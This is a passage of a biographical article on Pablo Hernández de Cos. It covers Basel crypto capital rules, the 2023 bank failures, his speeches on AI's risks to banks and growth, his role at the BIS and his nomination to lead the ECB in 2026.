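The bank must therefore fund the whole position with its own capital, and if the token becomes worthless, the loss falls on that capital and not on depositors. An ordinary company loan with a risk weight of 100% needs 8 cents of capital per euro. Most banks must also hold a buffer above the minimum, and at a ratio of 10.5%, a euro of Group 2 exposure needs €1.31 of capital.

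A bank's total Group 2 exposures also may not exceed 2% of its Tier 1 capital, and they should normally stay below 1%. A bank with €10 billion of Tier 1 capital can hold at most €200 million, and should usually stay below €100 million. If it held the full €200 million and every token became worthless, it would still have €9.8 billion of capital. The cap applies to gross positions, so a bank that owns €200 million of tokens and has bet the same amount on a fall in their price has reached the cap, even though its net risk is small. Hedges can fail in a panic, and the committee wanted to prevent very large positions that look safe only on a net basis.

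The Basel Committee first set a start date of 1 January 2025. It later moved the date to 1 January 2026 and tightened the wording on stablecoins, according to the law firm Ashurst's summary, *Prudential Requirements For Cryptoasset Exposures Amended*. The EU put a transitional version into law with a cap of 1%, and the British regulator had committed to the standard by August 2024, according to Skadden's *Bank Capital Standards for Cryptoasset Exposures Under the Basel Framework* (2024). The United States has not adopted the standard.

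In November 2025 the committee decided to speed up a review. Stablecoins had grown, several countries had passed laws to regulate them, and no stablecoin on the market met the conditions for Group 1. One of the main questions is how to treat permissionless blockchains, which anyone can join and no company controls. A token backed by government bonds can receive the same risk weight as a purely speculative one if it runs on such a network. In February 2026 the committee noted progress on the review and promised an update later in the year.

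Banks' crypto exposures were still only about €14 billion at the end of 2024, and Esho credits this with protecting them from swings in crypto prices. The standard may have helped keep exposures low, but it had not yet taken effect, so the banks were probably cautious partly by their own choice.

### The bank failures of 2023

In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a single day. The bank had put their deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and most of the deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. Within weeks, authorities had closed or rescued five banks, including Credit Suisse, one of the largest in Europe. Hernández de Cos put their combined assets at more than $1.1 trillion and the public support at roughly $500 billion, which he called a back-of-the-envelope estimate.

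The committee published its report on the episode in October 2023. It mainly blamed the banks' own boards and managers, who had neglected basic risks such as rising interest rates and reliance on a few types of depositor. It also criticised supervisors who had seen problems but not acted quickly enough. The report committed the members to work on better supervision and to consider whether the rules on liquidity and interest rate risk needed changing, but it set no new requirements for banks.

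The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank is a weak test of the Basel standards, because the United States had exempted banks like it from the full liquidity standard. Credit Suisse is a better test, because it met its capital requirements until the weekend of its rescue. Its capital could not save it once customers had lost trust in it. The work on supervision has since produced a review of the research, which the committee published in July 2025, but the rules have changed more slowly. In his 2026 lecture, Hernández de Cos still listed the definition and calibration of the requirements among the topics to explore.

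In April 2024, less than two months before he left, the Committee published the revised *Core principles for effective banking supervision*, the first update since 2012. The 29 principles apply mainly to bank supervisors and cover their independence, their powers and what they should expect of banks. The revision added climate-related financial risks and gave more weight to banks' ability to keep operating through disruptions such as cyberattacks, their dealings with non-bank lenders and funds, and the long-term viability of their business models. It took effect immediately and is still current in 2026. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use the principles to assess countries' supervision, which gives governments some reason to follow them.

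The principles are more useful to a country whose supervisors lack legal powers than to one whose supervisors hesitate to use the powers they have. Esho observed that supervision often fails because supervisors notice a risk but do not intervene.

### Statements on artificial intelligence

In September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Hernández de Cos read a conference audience a passage on the risks of digital banking, then revealed that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had written it. He added that the same model had described Eurofi, the host of the conference, as an affordable car. He argued that banks would still need human judgment, especially in unprecedented situations.

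In January 2024, shortly before the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hernández de Cos told the Financial Times (2024) that AI needed a coordinated global response and that the right solution was less likely without one. He said financial stability was only one part of the problem, and that if governments managed the other parts badly, AI "could change the course of history not necessarily for the good". He cited financial regulation as an area where countries still cooperated even though they no longer did so elsewhere. Prakash (2024) quoted him in *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation* as saying that countries could learn from this experience "to a certain extent".

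The Basel process shows that rivals can agree on detailed technical standards and check each other's rules. But the final part of Basel III took years to produce, and the largest financial power had still not adopted it at the start of 2026. Quick, binding rules for AI would need something stronger than the Basel process. Hernández de Cos said in the interview that common agreements were becoming harder to reach.

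He turned to banking in a speech on 17 April 2024 to the Institute of International Finance, a global association of financial firms. Hernández de Cos (2024), in *Managing AI in banking*, left open whether AI would make the financial system safer or more dangerous overall, but warned that, "left unchecked", it could amplify future crises. According to Central Banking's *Banks' AI models are flawed*, he said that the models rely heavily on historical patterns and miss how people behave under stress, and that they can make the financial cycle feed on itself more strongly. This could happen as follows:

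1. A bank trains a model on past loans and prices. Most of the data come from calm years.
2. During a boom few borrowers default, so the model's estimates of risk fall. The bank lends more, which pushes up the prices of houses and other assets, and the higher prices make the loans look safer still.
3. A shock hits. Depositors run and investors sell whatever they can, in ways that the data hardly cover.
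4. The model's estimates jump or become useless, and the bank cuts its lending and sells assets.
5. Other banks with similar models do the same. Prices fall further, the models register more risk, and the selling continues.

The last step depends on banks using similar models. Advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board also warned that widespread use of similar AI models can lead to correlated exposures and stronger market reactions (ESRB, 2025).

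All of these steps can happen without AI. Banks' older risk models also learned from calm years, and they failed in 2008. AI could make the problem worse if the models react faster, if few people understand their outputs, or if many banks buy them from the same few companies. It could also help if a model detects problems early and the bank acts before prices fall. Hernández de Cos acknowledged that nobody had yet seen these models go through a full financial cycle, so his warning was a hypothesis about the models of 2024. He thought the problems were manageable if supervisors adapted and worked together. He also wanted banks to make AI risks part of their day-to-day risk management (Jones, 2024, *Banks told to anticipate risks from using AI, machine learning*, Reuters).

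Since then, the committee's work on AI has been analysis and guidance. In May 2024 it published a report on the digitalisation of finance, its first on the risks of financial technology since 2018, according to Central Banking's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*. In November 2025 it approved principles for managing the risks of outside suppliers, which matter for AI because many banks buy their models or rent the computers that run them. A month later Esho said that depending on a few large language models was a risk for banks.

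In 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, consulted on sound practices for using AI in finance. In July the trade association GFMA (2026) sent its comments to Michelle Bowman, who chairs the board's committee on supervision and regulation. Bowman is also in charge of the American version of Basel III at the Federal Reserve.

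## General Manager of the BIS and nominee for the ECB presidency, 2024–2026

Hernández de Cos spent the year after his governorship teaching at IESE and writing as a fellow of Bruegel and the Peterson Institute. In May 2025 he published a paper on what the ECB should learn from the inflation of 2021–2023. Jones (2026) lists its proposals in *El independiente*, a profile of him for the newsletter 242econ. The ECB's 2021 strategy had called for especially forceful or persistent measures when interest rates were near their floor and there was a risk of falling prices. Hernández de Cos wanted the same response to any threat to the inflation target. He also wanted the ECB to separate bond purchases that repair a disrupted market from those that stimulate the economy, and to stop making unconditional promises about future interest rates. Such promises help when inflation is too low, but they delay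 a central bank's response when inflation suddenly rises. According to Jones, he now thinks the ECB should have started raising rates a quarter earlier in 2022.

### Running the BIS

On 11 November 2024, the BIS's board of directors chose Hernández de Cos to succeed Agustín Carstens, a former governor of the Mexican central bank, as General Manager for five years from 1 July 2025 (BIS, 2024). The board's chair was François Villeroy de Galhau, the governor of the Banque de France, who had sat with Hernández de Cos on the ECB Governing Council for six years.

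The General Manager is the chief executive of the BIS. He runs its staff, its research and its banking business, which consists mainly of taking deposits from central banks and investing their reserves. A board of central bank governors sets the policy he carries out. He has no say over any country's interest rates, and the committees that meet at the BIS write their own standards. However, he belongs to the Financial Stability Board and to the group of governors and supervisors that oversees the Basel Committee, according to the BIS's *Pablo Hernández de Cos*, so he has a voice on bank rules. Otherwise his influence comes from the bank's research and his speeches.

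### Simpler rules with the same resilience

In his Geneva lecture of 4 March 2026, Hernández de Cos asked whether regulators could simplify bank rules without weakening banks. The Basel framework has grown to about 1,850 pages. But he thought the Basel reforms had worked. Large banks' highest-quality capital had risen from less than 10% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to 14.3%.

His first candidate for simplification was the "capital stack", the minimum requirements and buffers that regulators have added one after another. These can overlap, so that one requirement limits a bank's use of the buffer above another. For example, a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and €250 billion of total assets needs Tier 1 capital of 6% of its risk-weighted assets, plus a 2.5% buffer that it may use up in a crisis, for a total of €8.5 billion. The leverage ratio separately requires 3% of total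 assets, or €7.5 billion. If the bank holds exactly €8.5 billion, it can lose only €1 billion of its €2.5 billion buffer before it breaches the leverage ratio. Banks were reluctant to use their buffers during the pandemic, and Hernández de Cos thought such overlaps might be one reason.

He also suggested automating the reports that banks send to supervisors, applying simpler rules to smaller banks, and leaving more to supervisors' judgment. Automation would save little, since he estimated that this reporting accounts for about 1.5% of banks' operating costs in Europe. Relying more on judgment could save more, but he acknowledged that requirements might then differ more between countries and become harder for outsiders to see. He presented all of these as topics for discussion and wanted countries to finish implementing Basel III first.

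Banks have long objected that capital requirements reduce lending, and the objection applies to simpler rules too. His answer in Geneva went further than his answer as chair of the Basel Committee. He said that when banks under stricter requirements cut lending, banks with more capital lend more, and non-bank lenders fill at least some of the remaining gap. Better-capitalised banks also lend more over the medium term.

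The part about other banks is convincing, but the part about non-banks fits poorly with the rest of the lecture. He also cited evidence that non-banks cut their lending to companies much more sharply than banks do in a crisis. A company that moves from a bank to a fund may therefore lose its loan when it most needs it.

He was also worried about stablecoins and gave a speech on them in Tokyo on 20 April. In Geneva he had said that some digital tokens function like money or bank deposits but lack the protections that make people trust those. A stablecoin's issuer typically holds bonds so that it can redeem the tokens for dollars. If holders doubt the bonds and rush to redeem their tokens, the issuer has to sell bonds quickly, which lowers their price and gives the remaining holders more reason to leave. Deposit insurance and central bank loans usually stop such runs at banks, but stablecoin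 holders generally have neither.

### Public debt and borrowed money

At the BIS's annual meeting on 28 June, Hernández de Cos (2026), in *Strengthening foundations for the future*, described both progress and peril in the world economy. Growth had held up in 2025 because tariffs turned out lower than expected, firms adapted to them, and optimism about AI encouraged spending. Since then, war in the Middle East had pushed up inflation. He was also concerned about high public debt combined with the growth of non-bank investors, such as hedge funds, that buy government bonds.

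Hedge funds often buy bonds with money borrowed from banks, using the bonds as collateral. If a bank lends €98 against €100 of bonds, the fund puts in €2 of its own, so a 2% fall in the price wipes out its stake. In the Geneva lecture, Hernández de Cos said that some funds had been able to borrow the full value of the bonds or even more. When prices fall, banks ask for more collateral, the funds sell bonds to raise it, and prices fall further. A government with large debts then has to pay much more to borrow.

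The central bank may have to buy bonds to calm the market, possibly while it is raising interest rates to fight inflation. Hernández de Cos accepted that such rescues would become more likely. He wanted them to be temporary, targeted and easy to reverse, and he asked governments to reduce their debts beforehand. In Geneva he had mentioned a more direct remedy, a minimum gap between the value of the collateral and the size of the loan. The Basel framework already includes such a minimum, but few countries apply it.

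### Artificial intelligence and growth

In Mumbai on 10 September, he gave his fullest account of AI. *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability* (Hernández de Cos, 2026) begins with the effects on demand, because they are already visible. The five largest technology companies were on course to spend more than $1 trillion on AI across 2025 and 2026. People in the industry expected global AI investment to grow from about $500 billion to $3–4 trillion by 2030.

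The effect on supply is less certain. In studies of tasks such as coding, consulting and professional writing, generative AI raised productivity by 10% to 65% and cut the time they took by roughly 20% to 50%. Less experienced workers gained the most. For whole economies, the median estimate he cited was that AI would add only about half a percentage point to annual productivity growth.

The two sets of figures are compatible, because most work consists of other tasks. If AI cuts costs by 30% in tasks that make up 15% of an economy's costs, the overall saving is 4.5%. Spread over ten years of adoption, that is just under half a percentage point a year. Hernández de Cos added that the total also depends on whether workers and capital move to where AI makes them most useful. Several of the studies he cited tested models that are now old, so the gains from newer ones may be larger.

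He called it encouraging that countries better prepared for AI in 2023 had since seen faster growth in labour productivity. This is weak evidence, since the IMF's index of preparedness measures things like good digital infrastructure and an educated workforce, which raise productivity even without AI. A BIS study of 56 economies and 16 industries found that the industries most exposed to AI grew faster in well-prepared countries. This is stronger evidence, because general advantages alone less easily explain it.

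He saw little displacement of workers so far, apart from early signs in customer support, programming and administration. But nearly 80% of firms had discussed automation plans in recent calls with investors. He was particularly concerned about informal workers in poorer countries, who have the least protection if they lose their work.

#### Three scenarios and the natural rate of interest

The natural rate of interest, or r-star, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slackens. Central banks can't observe it, but they need to estimate it to know whether their policy is tight or loose. If r-star is 0.5% and inflation is 2%, a policy rate of 2.5% is neutral. If AI has raised r-star to 1.5% without anyone noticing, the neutral rate is 3.5%, and a central bank that stays at 2.5% is stimulating the economy by mistake.

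Hernández de Cos described three scenarios from the BIS's annual report, each with a different path for r-star.

| Scenario | Growth | Natural rate | Pressure on inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded boost | The growth trend rises by a constant margin, as in the Industrial Revolution | Rises | Up |
| Transformative AI | AI improves itself and growth becomes explosive | Rises | Up |
| Demand bottleneck | Output grows at first and then stalls because people buy too little | Rises, then falls below its level before AI | Up, then down |

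In the first two scenarios, new equipment earns more, so firms want to borrow more to buy it. Interest rates have to be higher to balance the demand for loans with the supply of savings. The third scenario starts the same way, but as automation advances, more income goes to further investment in AI and less to wages. Displaced workers buy less, firms have fewer customers for what their machines can make, and eventually innovation is no longer profitable. Demand for loans then collapses, and r-star falls.

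The demand bottleneck seems the easiest of the three to dispute. The owners of AI firms also spend money, governments can tax and redistribute their profits, and central banks can cut interest rates. Output would stall only if all of this fell short, which is possible, partly because interest rates cannot go far below zero. People close to Hernández de Cos told Jones that he would not hesitate to buy bonds on a large scale again if rates were at their floor and inflation was still too low.

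Hernández de Cos gave no probabilities for the scenarios in the speech. He said the outcome depends on how much AI progress relies on consumer spending, how far competition reduces AI firms' profit margins, and how quickly their products and equipment lose value. A central bank can watch these factors for signs of which scenario is under way.

#### Cyberattacks and a possible bust

He thought that AI might favour attackers in cybersecurity, because an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender has to protect the whole system. A bank that finds and repairs 99% of its 1,000 weaknesses still has ten left. Defenders can use the same models to search their own systems before an attacker gets in, so attackers' advantage may shrink once defenders have caught up on repairs.

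In Geneva he had repeated his 2024 warning that similar AI models could make banks and traders act alike in a crisis. In Mumbai he was more concerned with how companies pay for AI itself. The boom could turn into a bust in these steps:

1. AI firms compete so hard that each keeps investing for fear of falling behind. Together they may build more than customers will pay for.
2. The largest firms' investment exceeds the cash they earn, so they borrow. A growing share comes from private credit, which means loans from investment funds that publish little about them.
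3. Chip makers and cloud companies buy shares in AI firms, and the AI firms promise to buy their chips and computing power. The companies come to depend on one another in ways that outsiders find hard to see or value.
4. Returns disappoint. Investors and lenders pull back, AI firms cancel projects, and their suppliers lose orders.
5. Share prices fall. Households hold more of their wealth in shares than they used to, so they cut their spending more than in earlier busts. Because American shares make up a large part of world markets, the losses spread abroad.

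Debt makes the fourth step worse. Suppose a company builds a $100 million data centre with $60 million of loans, and the data centre's value falls by half. The shareholders lose their whole $40 million and the lenders lose $10 million. If the company had paid for it all out of its own earnings, no lender would have lost money or had a reason to stop lending to others.

Hernández de Cos compared the boom to the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dotcom years. In each case the technology was real, but investors put in more than they could get back. He chose booms that ended badly, so the comparison shows how a bust could happen but is little evidence of how likely one is. He thought the speed and scale of the investment called for caution, but he did not predict a bust.

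### The contest for the ECB

By the time of the Mumbai speech, he was already effectively a candidate for the ECB presidency, though not formally. In February 2026 the Financial Times had reported that Lagarde planned to leave before the end of her term so that French President Emmanuel Macron could help choose her successor before an election that the far right might win. According to RTÉ, economists expected a package deal over several seats on the ECB's Executive Board. They saw Hernández de Cos and Klaas Knot, a former governor of the Dutch central bank, as the leading candidates for the presidency.

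He first needed the support of his own government, which he had criticised for years over pensions and the minimum wage. In June there were reports that Sánchez preferred his former deputy Nadia Calviño, though other sources denied this to Jones. In July the newspaper Expansión reported that the government had chosen Hernández de Cos. Mealha (2026) added in *Spain backs Hernández de Cos in first-ever bid for the ECB presidency* that Hernández de Cos would leave Basel only for the presidency. Spain would have put forward someone else for a lesser seat.

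He was also acceptable to the conservative PP, whose government had made him governor. The party's leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, reportedly told him in 2023 that he was counting on him for a future government, but Hernández de Cos had no interest in politics. In December 2026 Economía Digital's *La Eurocámara da luz verde a Hernández de Cos* (2026) appeared alongside headlines announcing that Sánchez had resigned as Socialist leader after an election defeat and that Feijóo would govern. Because the PP already found Hernández de Cos acceptable, a new government is unlikely to turn against the nomination.

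Lagarde announced on 29 October that she would leave in February 2027, almost nine months early. Board members Isabel Schnabel of Germany and Philip Lane of Ireland were also leaving in the first half of that year (Hürriyet Daily News, *Lagarde to step down as ECB chief in February*, 2026), so governments had three seats to share out. On 6 November the finance ministers' group announced two nominees for the presidency, Hernández de Cos and Knot.

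Knot and Hernández de Cos both had long experience of central banking and a reputation for compromise. Jones describes Knot as leaning towards higher interest rates and Hernández de Cos towards lower ones. He reports that Hernández de Cos broke a deadlock in September 2023 by accepting a last rate rise he had argued against, on the understanding that the other side would be equally open to an early cut.

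Nationality probably counted for more. Frank Elderson, who is also Dutch, already sat on the board, and by custom no country has two seats. France and Germany have more than 40% of the euro area's population, so no candidate could get the required majority if both objected. On 26 November the governments agreed on Hernández de Cos as president, with Laurence Boone of France and Markus Brunnermeier of Germany as board members, according to Xinhua. France and Germany each keep a seat, Spain returns to the board after losing its seat in June, and Ireland loses its seat.

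El Español's *La Eurocámara respalda el nombramiento de Hernández de Cos* (2026) referred to an account of the talks describing a sudden turn by Macron, chaos in Berlin and a German "betrayal" of the Dutch. The final distribution of seats is consistent with a trade of one post for another, but does not prove that one took place.

### The hearing of 7 December

Under the EU treaty, the leaders must consult the European Parliament and the ECB Governing Council, but neither can block an appointment. At his hearing before the Parliament's economic committee, Hernández de Cos said that supply shocks are the hardest test for monetary policy because they raise prices and weaken growth at the same time. He cited the energy prices that had soared with the conflict in Iran. If investors doubted that the ECB would contain inflation, he added, governments and businesses would pay more to borrow, according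 to Xinhua's *ECB nominee outlines priorities on inflation, financial stability, monetary sovereignty* (2026).

He would take over during such a shock. The ECB raised its deposit rate in June and September, to 2.5%. The European Commission expects inflation of 3.2% in 2026 and 3.1% in 2027, so the rate is still below zero after inflation. Whether that is too low depends partly on r-star, which he said in Mumbai would become harder to estimate.

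He told the committee that AI was raising demand more than supply for now, partly because rising share prices encouraged households to spend, but that it could later ease inflation if it made the economy much more productive. He also called for more European investment in data centres and computing capacity. In Mumbai he had warned of overinvestment and told countries to avoid wastefully copying one another's AI industries. The two positions are consistent if Europe has built too little and others too much, but that would be hard to judge during a boom.

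His other main subject was the digital euro, an electronic form of cash that the ECB would issue and anyone in the euro area could use. He said the project began as a way to let people pay digitally with central bank money, but that its strongest justification might now be monetary sovereignty. Europeans rely heavily on foreign companies to process their payments, and he warned that this could give those companies leverage over Europe.

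Visa and Mastercard suspended their operations in Russia in 2022, and Russians could still use their cards at home only because the country had its own payment network. A digital euro would protect Europe from a similar suspension only if enough people and shops used it. Banks fear that customers would move too much money out of deposits and into digital euros, and the ECB plans to limit how much each person can hold. Hernández de Cos promised to move as quickly as possible once the Parliament and the governments had passed the necessary law.

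The committee backed him by 41 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions, according to Economía Digital. The European Council had not appointed him by 8 December, although some headlines already called him president. El Español expects him to be appointed on 17 December and to take office on 8 February 2027. He would then leave the BIS 19 months into his five-year term.
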